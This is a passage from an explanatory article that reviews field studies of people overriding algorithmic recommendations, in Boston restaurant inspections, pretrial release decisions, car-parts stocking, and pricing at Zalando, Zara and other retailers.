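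*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, a theoretical paper by Athey, Bryan and Gans, shows that an employer who wants effort from an employee, such as a recruiter who needs to stay alert, is more likely to give her the final decision and to invest less in making the AI reliable. This makes sense only if her effort produces useful information. For a job like the one at the 15 firms, the employer might do better to let the recruiter spend her time on something else.

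### Restaurant inspections in Boston

Food inspectors are more likely than the hiring managers to have private information, because they visit the same neighbourhood for two years and see restaurants from the inside. *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2023) evaluated a pilot that tested how well inspectors use that information. An early draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), identifies the city as Boston. The figures below come from a later draft, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues), unless otherwise noted.

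Boston's 20 to 30 inspectors were supposed to visit every restaurant twice a year but reached only 40% of them, so their choice of restaurants mattered. The city scored each visit by adding up points for violations, with one point for a minor defect such as standing water, two for a critical violation and five for a direct risk of food-borne illness, such as poor refrigeration.

For eight weeks in early 2016, the city compared three ways of choosing which restaurants to inspect. Inspectors ranked the restaurants in their area in the order they planned to visit them. A simple algorithm ranked them by their average number of past violations. A complex algorithm used a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the data. It drew on past inspections and on reviews, ratings and business details from Yelp. It was one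 of the winners of an open contest that more than 700 people signed up for.

The city then combined the top restaurants from each ranking into one list per inspector, shuffled the order and asked the inspectors to work down it. They visited 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists. The analysis covers restaurants that at least one method ranked in its top 20.

| Who ranked the restaurant in the top 20 | Restaurants | Visited | Share visited | Average violation points |
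|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector only | 293 | 171 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple algorithm only | 97 | 28 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Complex algorithm only | 108 | 29 | 27% | 11.8 |
| More than one | 176 | 52 | 30% | 14.5 |

Inspectors found far more violations at restaurants chosen by either algorithm than at those they chose themselves. The difference of about five points is equivalent to one extra serious health risk per visit. The complex algorithm improved on the simple one by only 0.15 points, so the city could have improved its results greatly with a column of averages in a spreadsheet. The pilot included too few visits to rule out that the Yelp data helped, because the true difference between the two algorithms could be as large as four points in either direction.

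Later research suggests one reason the reviews may have added little. INFORMS's *Can Online Reviews Replace Health Inspectors* (2026) describes a study of New York restaurants by Chiara Farronato and Georgios Zervas. They found that Yelp reviews contain useful information about problems customers can notice, such as pests and spoiled food, but little about many of the less visible hazards inspectors check for.

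The inspectors were about twice as likely to visit a restaurant that only they had picked as one that only an algorithm had picked, and nearly all of them had this preference. Suppose they had made their 280 visits to the 176 restaurants that more than one method had picked and to 104 that only an algorithm had picked. If the restaurants they skipped were as bad as the ones they visited from the same row of the table, they would have found about 3,770 violation points, 46% more than the roughly 2,580 they did find.

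That "if" is the selective labels problem again, because nobody knows how clean the skipped restaurants were. Inspectors might have visited only the algorithms' picks that they already suspected. The algorithms' lists would then look better than they were, partly because of the inspectors' own judgment. Glaeser and colleagues checked whether inspectors had favoured the restaurants the algorithms ranked highest, and found that they had not. This is reassuring, but the check could not detect choices based on something only the inspectors knew, such as a cook's reputation.

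It is also somewhat unclear what the 6.8 measures. The city asked inspectors for the order in which they planned to visit restaurants, not where they expected the most violations. The two should be close, because inspectors were told to put the riskiest places first. But an inspector might have put a restaurant at the top because it was next door to another one, which would not be evidence of a bad forecast.

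### Why the inspectors went elsewhere

When the city asked inspectors afterwards why they had overruled the lists, they most often cited distance. They said the lists ignored it, and that they had tried to visit nearby restaurants while giving priority to those most likely to have violations. This could be a good reason. A restaurant picked by the algorithm yielded about 1.7 times as many violation points as one picked by an inspector, so an inspector who saved enough travel time to make 70% more visits would have found just as many.

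The records do not support this explanation. When inspectors left one restaurant for the next, their list often included a restaurant picked by the algorithm that was closer than the one they went to. Glaeser and colleagues also found little sign of other benefits. The restaurants the inspectors chose were not significantly more overdue for a visit, did not have more of the serious violations and were not noticeably more popular with customers.

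The inspectors may have trusted their own rules of thumb. People involved in the pilot said that inspectors associated violations with chains, seafood restaurants, older businesses and cheaper ones. The restaurants that only inspectors ranked highly had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 3.2 years for the simple algorithm's picks and 1.7 years for the complex algorithm's. The differences on the other features were small, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

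Dislike of algorithms is a less likely explanation. The city told inspectors that its data team had added restaurants to their lists, but did not say that an algorithm had chosen them. The inspectors also reportedly liked the idea of using data.

Inspectors mostly kept to their original plans, so the algorithms' better predictions did "not fully translate into improved decisions", as Kim and colleagues write in their summary for managers. When inspectors did visit the algorithms' picks, they found more violations. The city kept experimenting with targeting for a few years and then returned to its old system.

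Kim and colleagues interviewed 55 inspection departments, and all of them gave inspectors considerable authority over whom to visit, as Boston did. In an earlier round of 29 departments, described in the later draft, about three-quarters were behind on their inspections, but only seven used any data-driven method to set priorities. Many of the others thought they needed more data or expertise first, although all of them had the inspection histories that the simple algorithm in Boston used. Every department that had tried a more sophisticated method had gone back to a simpler one.

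Over 70% of these departments rated inspectors' discretion as important or very important. One manager cited restaurants near a baseball stadium, which get busier when the season starts and may fall behind on hygiene. Inspectors know this, but it may not be in the program's data. The game schedule is public, though, so a city could add it to the model, and inspectors would then need another reason to depart from the score.

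The interviews also show that people do not always use the tools they are given. At one department, an algorithm based on Twitter posts had proved 64% more effective than inspectors. Yet 39% of the department's 36 inspectors never consulted its algorithmic recommendations, and only four did so every week.

### The judges who beat the algorithm

The hiring and inspection studies report mostly averages, which could hide a few people whose overrides are excellent. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) looked at individual judges in a US city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm recommended a decision in each case, and the judge could override it.

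When a judge releases someone whom the algorithm would have detained, the court soon learns whether he misbehaves. The selective labels problem arises when she detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, because the court never learns whether she was right. A judge who detains too many people therefore gets almost no evidence of her errors. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical methods to estimate the accuracy of overrides despite the missing outcomes.

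They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm and made fairer decisions. This result reflects worse on human judgement than the one from the 15 firms, because most of these judges could not tell which recommendations were wrong, even though they are experienced and can see the defendant in person.

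Angelova and colleagues found what they call suggestive evidence of what set the best judges apart. These judges were more likely to use relevant private information and less likely to overreact to striking events. A comparable hiring manager would notice that an applicant's last three jobs ended when the employer closed, and would not reject applicants just because they reminded her of a recent bad hire.

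If managers in firms divide the same way, banning all overrides would improve most managers' decisions but lose the knowledge of the best ones. To identify the best, a firm needs enough cases per manager and a way to deal with the missing outcomes. It cannot rely on seniority or confidence, because a judge whose overrides are random may be as sure of them as one who is usually right.

### Goals that the score leaves out

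All these studies judge overrides by an outcome the researchers could measure: how long workers stay, how many violations an inspector finds, or whether a defendant misbehaves before trial. A manager who cares about something else will do worse by that measure even if she makes no mistakes. For example, an inspector who skips a dirty restaurant to visit one that is long overdue finds fewer violations in order to keep coverage regular. In their 2019 draft, Glaeser and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply poor decisions by inspectors, who may have other aims, such as fairness.

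We can test whether overrides served another goal when there are data on that goal. Hiring managers, for example, might have accepted shorter tenure in return for more productive workers. Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour, such as calls answered or tests marked, for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. Managers with a high exception rate did not hire more productive people. Given the statistical uncertainty, a manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average could have gained at most about 1% in output per hour, while her hires' tenure was 6% shorter. A similar check in Boston found that inspectors' overrides brought no clear gain in travel distance, overdue visits or the seriousness of violations. So the overrides are not explained by the goals that managers were most likely to mention or that their employers most obviously shared.

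Fairness is a stronger reason to override a score. The 2019 draft found that both algorithms were more likely than inspectors to pick restaurants with ethnic cuisine, and some inspection departments are sensitive to such targeting. Past violations also partly reflect how strict the previous inspector was, so a strict inspector could push a restaurant up the ranking. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) found a similar problem in Chicago, where a model used to schedule inspections treated them unequally. An inspector who overrode such a score to spread visits more evenly would find fewer violations but might still be right, though nobody has shown that Boston's inspectors did this.

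A violation count also doesn't measure deterrence, which is another goal of inspections. A restaurant with a clean record may stay clean because its owner expects a visit. If the city sends inspectors only to places with bad records, the owner may notice and become less careful, but that effect would take longer to appear than an eight-week pilot.

Decision-makers sometimes pursue goals their employer doesn't share. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards. The judges apparently did this to protect themselves, and the public gained little, since misconduct before trial hardly changed.

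Recommendations can also protect people from blame for decisions that feel risky. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation, and found that a recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. Her results fit the idea that a recommendation changes how much blame a judge risks. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to it. Similarly, a manager whose new hire leaves after a week can point to the score if it was green, but not if it was red.

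An override that lowers the measured result may therefore be a mistake, or it may benefit the employer or the person who made it, and the employer should respond differently in each case. Some retailers have run randomised tests of overrides, which can measure the effect on a chosen outcome but not whether that outcome is the right one. If the person overriding the score is pursuing a goal that the employer shares and can measure, the simplest response is to build that goal into the score. Boston could have grouped each inspector's list by street, and an inspector who still went elsewhere could no longer have given distance as the reason.

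## Retailers that tested whether managers' overrides pay

A firm can test whether its managers' overrides improve results by ignoring a random share of them, following the program's recommendation in those cases and comparing the outcomes. Neither Boston nor the 15 employers ran such a test. It removes the selective labels problem because the firm sees what happens both when it accepts overrides and when it ignores them. Retailers are well placed to run the test because they make the same kind of decision for thousands of products and can measure the profit within weeks or months.

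### Car parts that buyers refused to drop

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a US chain that sells replacement car parts. A car has about 30,000 parts, and most fit only that model, so demand for any one part is low and the average part sits on the shelf for about a year. But a customer whose car won't start won't wait for a back order, so a store without the part loses the sale.

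The chain built a tool that forecast demand for each part at each store from local car registrations, the weather and the part's sales history. The tool flagged poor sellers for removal. Buyers at head office could veto a removal, and *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) gives their override rate as 71%.

For each part in the main analysis, the chain picked about 15% of the stores at random and followed the tool there, whatever the buyer wanted. It followed the buyer in the other 85%. A store could follow the tool for one part and the buyer for another, so a few stores with good locations could not distort the comparison. The trial lasted 12 months.

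The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. A part can lose money even if it sells, because the chain puts the cost of holding it at 25% of the purchase price. If that is a yearly cost, a part that the chain buys for $40 and sells for $60 earns $20 per sale but costs $10 for each year on the shelf. If it sells only once in three years, the chain loses $10 on it.

Overrides lowered profitability on average, but their effect differed between new and old parts. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) reports that overrides raised profitability by more than 23% for parts that were new to the market but lowered it for mature and declining parts, which made up most of the range. The evidence for this difference is stronger than the evidence for the average loss. The difference remained clear when the researchers changed their assumptions,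 while the average loss was significant only at the 10% level in most of those checks.

New parts have no sales history for the tool to learn from, but buyers can learn about demand from suppliers. While a car is under warranty, dealers do the repairs with parts from the manufacturers, so the manufacturers learn which parts are selling before the chain does. Buyers told the researchers that they often exchange such information with suppliers. Private information of this kind can justify an override. The experiment did not record which overrides came from a supplier's tip, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

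A later study of a car-parts retailer looked more closely at when managers' judgement improves a stocking model. Choi, Forker, Grabner and Sedatole describe it in FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance*. In one product category, managers overrode 48% of the model's recommendations. They made the right decision 53% of the time. In 38% of all decisions they overrode the model when they probably shouldn't have, and in about 10% they left its recommendation alone when they could have improved on it (the figures are rounded).

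These shares imply that only about 10 of every 48 overrides, or one in five, were right, far below the threshold of one half. Managers who followed the model every time would have been right in about 80% of cases. The study did not randomise anything, so these figures depend on the researchers' estimates of which decision was right, but the figures are consistent with the loss in the 2020 experiment.

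The managers' judgement did help where the model was weak, with new products and with parts whose demand fluctuated a lot, but they overrode the model only slightly more often in those cases. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise an override rate of 48% to about 50%. Managers who knew exactly where the model was weak would have concentrated their overrides there much more.

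Pressure from other people led to some of the bad overrides. The retailer supplied both its own stores and independent ones. Managers reported that the independent owners seemed more careful with cash and saw the model as a ploy to sell them more stock. When managers overrode the model, they stocked less than it recommended 7% of the time for company stores and 37% of the time for independent stores, where they often left out parts that would probably have sold. AICPA & CIMA's *Predictive Analytics* (2023), a summary from the accountancy bodies that supported the research, adds that generalist analysts made better decisions than specialists who worked only on the product range. It links the value of intervention to finding varied information that the model cannot capture, which may be easier for a generalist.

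### Correcting the forecast instead of the decision

Buyers who veto a removal replace the tool's whole decision, including how it weighs costs. They could instead correct only the demand forecast and let the algorithm work out how much to stock. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) tested this at a spare-parts chain and found that the adjustments raised profitability by 4.92% compared with automation alone.

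This is the best evidence from retailing that managers' discretion can improve results. It suggests that people do better when they supply what they know about demand and leave the calculation to the program. But the earlier trial covered only parts the tool had already flagged for removal, so the change in method may not explain the whole difference between a loss of 5.77% and a gain of 4.92%.

A merchant who changes a forecast adds some error of her own along with her knowledge. Kesavan and colleagues derive the condition under which the knowledge outweighs the error. Let *e* be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus true demand) and *c* the merchant's change. The error after the change is *e* + *c*, and its variance is

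var(*e*) + var(*c*) + 2 cov(*e*, *c*).

If the average change is close to zero, the forecast improves only when cov(*e*, *c*) is below −½ var(*c*). So when a manager raises a forecast by ten units, the algorithm must have been more than five units too low on average. This is the numerical version of the rule that an override helps only if the aid is wrong more than half the time. The merchants met the condition easily, since for every ten units of change the algorithm had been off by about 8.7 units in the direction they corrected.

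The tenth of products with the highest margins produced about two-thirds of the total gain from merchants' adjustments. The top three-tenths produced slightly more than all of it, because adjustments reduced profit on some low-margin products. Yet merchants changed the forecasts for 79% of established products with low margins, almost as many as the 82% for those with high margins. The chain could apparently have earned slightly more, with far less work, by telling merchants to leave the forecasts for low-margin products alone.

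Merchants' adjustments cut the average squared forecast error by more than half for new products but hardly changed it for established ones. They still raised profit on established products with high margins, so a firm that judges its merchants only by forecast accuracy could miss some of their contribution.

### Discounts that Zalando blocked

The car-parts researchers identified the profitable overrides only afterwards. To use such a finding, a firm has to recognise good overrides before carrying them out. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) tried to do this at the online fashion retailer Zalando, where three of the four researchers worked, in *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*.

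Zalando's software forecasts how much of each product the company will sell in each country at 15 levels of discount. It then chooses a discount between 0% and 70% to maximise profit while meeting a revenue target. Built-in limits keep it from changing prices too abruptly. Category managers, who each look after one part of the range, can replace the software's price with a lower one. On a given day, about 7% of products had a price set by a manager, and these products brought in about 15% of revenue. The managers notice trends that don't show up in the data, but they set the same discount in every country, whereas the software sets one for each.

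The researchers ranked the managers' proposals by the difference between the profit margin the forecasts predicted at the manager's price and at the software's price. Their first experiment covered only the bottom half of this ranking, because blocking good proposals could have cost Zalando money. It included 32,897 products in 12 countries. For 15 days, Zalando blocked the managers' discounts for a random half of the product groups and let them through for the rest, without telling the managers.

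Blocking these discounts raised prices by 30% and cut sales by 65%, but profit rose by 237%. The percentage is so high partly because the original profit was probably small, as some of these products were losing money at the managers' prices. The ranking also separated bad proposals from less bad ones. The profit from blocking was 58% smaller for proposals in the better half of the sample.

Zalando then ran a 13-day experiment on about 650,000 products in eight countries, and blocked every proposal in the treatment group. On the products that managers wanted to discount, prices rose by 14% and revenue fell by 38%, with no clear effect on profit. But blocking the better half of the proposals reduced profit, while blocking the worse half seemed to increase it, though the increase could have been due to chance.

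The experiment lasted only two weeks, and a longer one might have found a smaller gain from blocking managers' discounts. Managers often propose discounts to clear excess stock, and Zalando may have to sell a coat for even less at the end of the season if nobody buys it now.

The software's own forecasts can identify overrides that improve on its decisions. Huelden and colleagues suggest that many harmful discounts suit one country but not the others, which a country-by-country forecast can detect. Many helpful discounts are price cuts that the forecast also favours but the software's built-in limits prevent. In those cases, the manager's knowledge of the market gives Zalando a reason to exceed the limit. But if a manager knows about a trend that the forecast has missed, Zalando may mistake her discount for an error and block it.

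### Prices set by people who know the customer

Shop managers talk to customers and can see what nearby competitors are doing, so they may have more private information than category managers at a head office. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* analyses a Chinese pharmacy chain's test of whether shop managers could use this information to set prices. For four months in 2018, the managers of ten pharmacies could set the prices of 48 over-the-counter medicines within a range chosen by the company. The researchers compared these medicines with similar ones that head office continued to price in the same shops.

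The managers changed little in the first two months. In the next two, they raised prices by 5.7% on average, mostly on expensive medicines. Sales fell by 7.5%, and revenue fell significantly. Less experienced managers and shops with few competitors nearby accounted for much of the loss. Part of the managers' pay depended on revenue, so they had a reason to avoid losing it.

Although the chain lost revenue, it may not have lost profit. If a pharmacy buys a medicine for 50 yuan and sells it for 100, raising the price to 105.70 and selling 7.5% fewer boxes would increase its profit by about 3%. But the chain also wanted to keep its reputation for low prices, and such increases would damage it.

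In laboratory versions of the task, participants raised prices less when information about demand and competition was on the screen than when they had to click to find it. They seem to have focused on the price in front of them and underestimated the sales they would lose. If managers make bad overrides for the same reason, a better display might prevent some of them without taking away anyone's authority.

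Discretion had a better result in car lending. *The Effectiveness of Field Price Discretion* estimates that a lender's local sales force raised profits by about 11% by adjusting prices, but that a central system that optimised prices could have raised profits by up to 20% above what the lender actually earned. Discretion can therefore improve on poor central prices and still fall short of good ones, so overrides may become less useful when a firm improves its pricing software.

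For *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer worked with a US aluminium retailer whose salespeople price each order separately. They built a model for each salesperson that predicted the price she would charge from facts such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order and the client's identity. The model copied her usual pricing and applied it more consistently than she did, but did not try to find the best price.

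In an eight-day experiment with more than 2,000 quotes, the salespeople were shown prices from models of their own pricing for a random selection of quotes. They could accept the model's price, move towards it or ignore it. Showing them the price raised profit by 11%, or $10.95 per item on a quote. People who price many orders a day can be swayed by a vivid remark on the phone or by losses earlier in the day, and the model's price showed each salesperson what she would normally charge.

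The researchers then estimated by simulation that profits would have been 4.9% higher if the models had set every price instead of the salespeople, even though the models had no data on what clients said on the phone. The estimated gain was 7.8% for a hybrid in which another model predicted whether the salesperson or the model of her would earn more on each quote, and assigned the quote accordingly. The salespeople got the more complex orders, such as those with many items or with metal that needed processing. The retailer did not test full automation or the hybrid on real clients, so neither figure is directly comparable with the 11% from the experiment.

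### Permitting only some overrides

Zalando's ranking and the aluminium hybrid both suggest that a firm can manage overrides by recording them, measuring what they add, predicting which ones will help and allowing only those.

The record has to include the program's recommendation, the manager's decision and what was known at the time, such as the product's age and margin. It should also include the manager's reason. If a buyer keeps a part because a supplier expects demand to rise, the firm can later check whether such tips were reliable.

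To score an override, the firm compares the override's result with what the program's recommendation would have produced. This is fairly easy for forecasts, because the manager's forecast and the program's can both be compared with actual sales. Demand planners call the improvement in accuracy "forecast value added". In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Goodwin and De Baets analysed around 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved forecasts for only just over half of products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually improved them.

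Scoring a price or a stocking decision is harder because the firm sees the result only of the choice it made, which is known as the selective labels problem. The firm therefore needs to ignore some overrides at random, as the car-parts chain did. Without such a test, people may never discover their mistakes. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite theoretical work by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a fully rational person keeps overruling a machine because she sees results only when she decides to act, and so never learns how good the machine is.

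The scores then show which features separate good overrides from bad ones. Suppose that managers at a chain override 400 recommendations on new products and 1,600 on old ones. A random test shows that an override earns $2 more than the program's choice on a new product and $1 less on an old one. Compared with following the program throughout, the chain loses $800 if it permits every override and gains $800 if it permits only those on new products.

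If a firm divides its overrides too finely, for example by manager, product type and region, many groups will contain only a few cases, and some will look good or bad by luck. Even Zalando's larger experiment could not establish that the worse half of the proposals reduced profit. The firm should keep testing a small random share of overrides after it adopts the rule, because better software or a change in the managers' information can turn a good group into a bad one.

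### Who should have the final say

Zalando's managers did not know about the experiment, so they had no reason to behave differently. Under a permanent rule, they would notice that some of their proposals had no effect. A buyer whose vetoes the firm ignores has less reason to call her suppliers, and her information may get worse. Athey, Bryan and Gans model this concern, and in their model an employer may let a person make the final decision so that she keeps making an effort. Letting her override only some decisions limits the problem, because she still has reason to make an effort where she keeps her authority. Losing her effort on old car parts matters less, since her overrides there were losing money.

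A person can also have good information but want something different from the firm. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, asks when the firm should still let such a person decide. In Xu's model, the firm gains from doing so only if it would make the same choice with that person's information.

Head office should let a buyer override the program only if her information is strong enough to outweigh the difference in what they want. Suppose head office wants to stock a part if it has at least a 40% chance of selling, but the buyer hates empty shelves and wants to stock it at 20%. The program estimates 35%. If the buyer's call to a supplier will move the estimate to either 60% or 10%, head office should let her decide, because both would stock the part at 60% and drop it at 10%. But if the call can only move the estimate to 45% or 25%,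 she will stock the part whatever she hears, so head office does better to follow the program and drop it.

This gives a firm a reason to treat equally well-informed managers differently. The managers who supplied car-parts stores had much the same role for both kinds of store, but at independent stores they gave in to owners with other interests. Xu also shows that requiring a person to make every decision can produce worse results than using no person at all.

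### Advice for people who follow only some of it

Firms usually design recommendations as if managers will follow all of them. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that this can do harm when a good plan has several steps. In their basic model, a person follows the program with probability θ and otherwise does what she did before:

actual policy = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × old policy.

Suppose that a shop manager usually places one large order on Monday and earns €80 a week. A program recommends a small order on Monday and another on Wednesday, which would earn €100. But if she orders little on Monday and forgets the Wednesday order, the shelves run empty and she earns only €20. If she follows each recommendation 60% of the time, the average comes to

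0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20) = €72.80.

The shop would earn more if it had never bought the program. The new plan pays only if she follows each recommendation more than 75% of the time. For a less reliable manager, the best advice is to keep placing the large order, even though two small orders would be better. The pricing algorithm in the German laboratory experiment had a similar weakness. Participants followed its recommendations to cut the price, but not always its recommendations to raise it again.

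Grand-Clément and Pauphilet find that even rare departures from a program's recommendations can sometimes make results far worse than either following the program every time or keeping the old practice. Before introducing a new tool, a firm should therefore estimate how often managers will follow it, and calculate the results at several values of that rate, θ.

The firm can also improve the recommendations that people are most likely to reject. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe work by Sun and colleagues in the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, where software recommended a box for each order. The software didn't account for the fact that some items can be folded or squashed, so workers often packed an order in a smaller box. At other times they may have used a larger box to save effort. Sun and colleagues predicted which recommendations workers had more than a 50% chance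 of overruling, and changed those. Departures from the recommendations fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. At Zara, researchers tried instead to change what country managers focused on when they set clearance prices.

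## Zara's country managers and the markdown tool

Twice a year, the Spanish fashion chain Zara holds an end-of-season clearance sale that usually lasts 10 to 12 weeks. In each country, a country manager sets the sale prices with the help of a small committee and can lower them every week. Zara gave these managers a tool that recommended prices, but many of them overrode it about half the time. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) examines why, using 374,366 pricing decisions from seven sales between 2010 and 2013.

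Zara prices clothes in batches. All the basic skirts that cost €24.99 during the season get the same clearance price, and a manager can merge them with the €29.99 skirts at a single price. Under company rules, she can't raise a price during the sale or split skirts she has merged, so each merger leaves her with one fewer price to set each week. When the sale ends, Zara sells the leftovers to wholesalers, sometimes by weight.

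### Clearing the stock or earning the most from it

Before the tool arrived, managers worked from a weekly report of stock and sales. It included a figure that Zara called rotation, the number of weeks the remaining stock would last at the current rate of sales. If the stock would outlast the sale, managers usually cut the price. They also cut prices to merge two batches. Most aimed to sell at least 90% of the stock, though Zara had set no such target.

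The tool was instead designed to maximise revenue over the whole sale, including the money from wholesalers. It forecast demand at each possible price and then searched for the prices that would bring in the most. Zara has already paid for the clothes by the time the sale starts, so it does best by maximising revenue, even if some remain unsold.

Suppose a manager has 100 coats and ten weeks to sell them. At €40 she sells six a week, so 60 coats bring in €2,400. At €20 she sells all 100 for €2,000. Under the old rule she would choose €20, because at six a week the coats would last almost 17 weeks. That costs Zara €400, plus whatever a wholesaler would have paid for the other 40 coats. Halving the price would raise revenue only if she sold more than twice as many coats, and she has only 100.

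Zara measures a sale's success by a ratio it calls *Y*, the sale revenue divided by what the initial stock would have earned at regular prices. If the coats cost €80 during the season, *Y* is 2,400/8,000, or 30%, at the higher sale price and 25% at the lower one. The sale price doesn't change the denominator, so the prices that maximise revenue also maximise *Y*.

### The pilot in Belgium and Ireland

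In *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer*, Caro and Gallien (2011) describe how they built the tool with Zara and tested it in the clearance sale for the 2008 autumn-winter season. In Belgium, the tool recommended prices for 12 groups of more classic women's clothes, while managers priced eight groups of younger fashion in the old way. In Ireland it was the other way round. Managers could reject the recommendations but mostly followed them.

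In Belgium, *Y* was 0.5 percentage points higher for the classic groups than for the younger ones. In seven other western European countries, where managers priced everything themselves, *Y* was 2.2 points lower for the classic groups. The tool therefore seems to have raised *Y* by 2.7 points in Belgium. The same calculation gives 2.6 points for Ireland, or 3.1 without one product group for which managers had repeatedly rejected the recommendations. Caro and Gallien averaged 2.7 and 3.1 to get 2.9 points. Since *Y* is usually about 50%, this means 5.8% more revenue. Including the rejected group would make it about 5.3%, so the finding does not depend on leaving that group out.

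In Belgium, the tool cut the prices of the more expensive classic clothes early, and 85.1% of them sold, compared with 82.2% in Ireland, where managers set the prices. In Ireland, the tool kept the prices of the cheaper clothes higher, and only 80.3% of them sold, compared with 89.9% in Belgium, where managers set those prices. A manager who judged the tool by leftover stock would have thought it was failing in Ireland.

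One week, managers set their own prices for the excluded Irish group, and the tool overestimated sales at those prices by 35%. They concluded that its recommended prices were too high, and in the following weeks they overrode it whenever it disagreed with them. The laboratory forecasters who gave up on a model after seeing it err behaved similarly. The tool's weekly forecasts were off by about 24% on average, and participants in Zara's pricing meetings at first judged it mainly by those errors. The project team had to work to shift the discussion to revenue, which the recommended prices raised despite the errors.

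### Overrides after the rollout

Zara paid managers in proportion to the revenue they generated, so after the pilot it expected them to follow the tool voluntarily. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers had to use the tool but could override it. In the other countries, a franchisee (a separate company that runs Zara stores under licence) set the prices and could ignore the tool.

In the autumn-winter sale of 2010, managers of company-owned stores accepted the recommended price in 61.0% of cases, set a lower one in 22.6% and a higher one in 16.4%. Franchise managers accepted it in 46.4% of cases and set a lower one in 38.5%. Managers often cut prices that the tool recommended leaving unchanged. The median recommended cut was zero, while the median actual cut was 19.9%.

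Even these acceptance rates may overstate the tool's influence, because nobody recorded what price a manager had in mind before she saw the recommendation. In her dissertation, *Essays on Social and Behavioral Aspects of Apparel Supply Chains*, Saez de Tejada Cuenca found that managers were more likely to accept a price that fitted their old rule, so some may have been following that rule and arrived at the tool's price by coincidence.

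Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca attribute the overrides largely to status quo bias, a preference for the familiar even when a better option is available. The tool's design may have encouraged this bias. Zara had modelled the screen on the old weekly reports, so the run-out time was still prominent. The researchers argue that stock attracted more of the managers' attention than revenue did. A manager can see unsold coats, but total revenue is a forecast until the sale ends. The tool did forecast revenue for any price she typed in, so she had the relevant number if she looked for it.

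If managers were still using the old rule, they would have overridden the tool more often when stock was selling slowly. They might also have overridden it more often when they had many prices to set, since merging batches would reduce their work. The researchers tested both ideas using data from the 2010 sale, adjusting for differences between countries, product groups and weeks.

| | Company-owned stores | Franchises |
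|---|---|---|
| Average chance of an override | 39.0% | 53.6% |
| Each extra week to run out of stock: chance of an override | up 2.3% (0.91 points) | up 1.8% (0.98 points) |
| Each extra week to run out of stock: size of the deviation | up 10.8% | up 5.2% |
| Each extra price to set: chance of an override | up 6.8% (2.64 points) | down 2.8% (1.5 points) |
| Each extra price to set: size of the deviation | up 22.6% | no significant change |

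The percentages are relative to the averages. In company-owned stores, for example, each extra week adds 2.3% of 39.0%, or about 0.9 percentage points. If a batch of coats would take five weeks longer to run out, the chance of an override rises from 39.0% to about 43.5%. The effect is consistent but too small to explain most of the overrides.

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca acknowledge that such records cannot prove that a particular bias caused the overrides. A manager might have taken slow sales as a sign that the tool was too optimistic, or wanted to free shelf space for the new collection. The dissertation also gives some reason to doubt that managers cared only about stock. Saez de Tejada Cuenca compared several models of the prices managers had set before the tool existed. A model in which managers wanted revenue but disliked losses fitted 11% better than one in which they wanted only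 revenue, and several times better than one in which they wanted only to clear stock. These results are preliminary and come from a very small dataset. They would be consistent with managers wanting revenue all along and using the run-out time as a rough guide to it.

### More prices to set

At the start of the 2010 sale, a manager had to set more than 200 prices across 20 product groups. When managers of either kind overrode the tool, they typically used one fewer price in a group than the tool had recommended. This saved them work but probably lost revenue, because the pilot had shown that a wider range of prices earned more.

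Managers of company-owned stores overrode the tool more often when they had more prices to set, even though they could have saved more time by accepting its prices. It can be reasonable to accept a slightly worse price to save hours of analysis, but the tool had already done the analysis.

Franchise managers seem to have relied more on the tool when the work got harder. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca suggest that these managers may have seen it as a tool for complicated problems. Franchise managers also worked apart from one another, at the franchise companies. The managers of company-owned stores all set their prices at Zara's headquarters in Spain, and may have felt that they had to prove themselves to their colleagues when the work got harder. The study didn't test either explanation.

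The evidence for the franchise managers' response is also weaker. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca repeated the analysis in *E-Companion to Believing in Analytics*, using four ways of allowing for differences between countries. The increase in overrides at company-owned stores appeared in all four, but the decrease at franchises was statistically significant in only one. Even if the decrease is real, it does not show that franchise managers judged the tool well, because managers who accept its prices for lack of time will accept bad prices as readily as good ones.

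### Two changes to the screen

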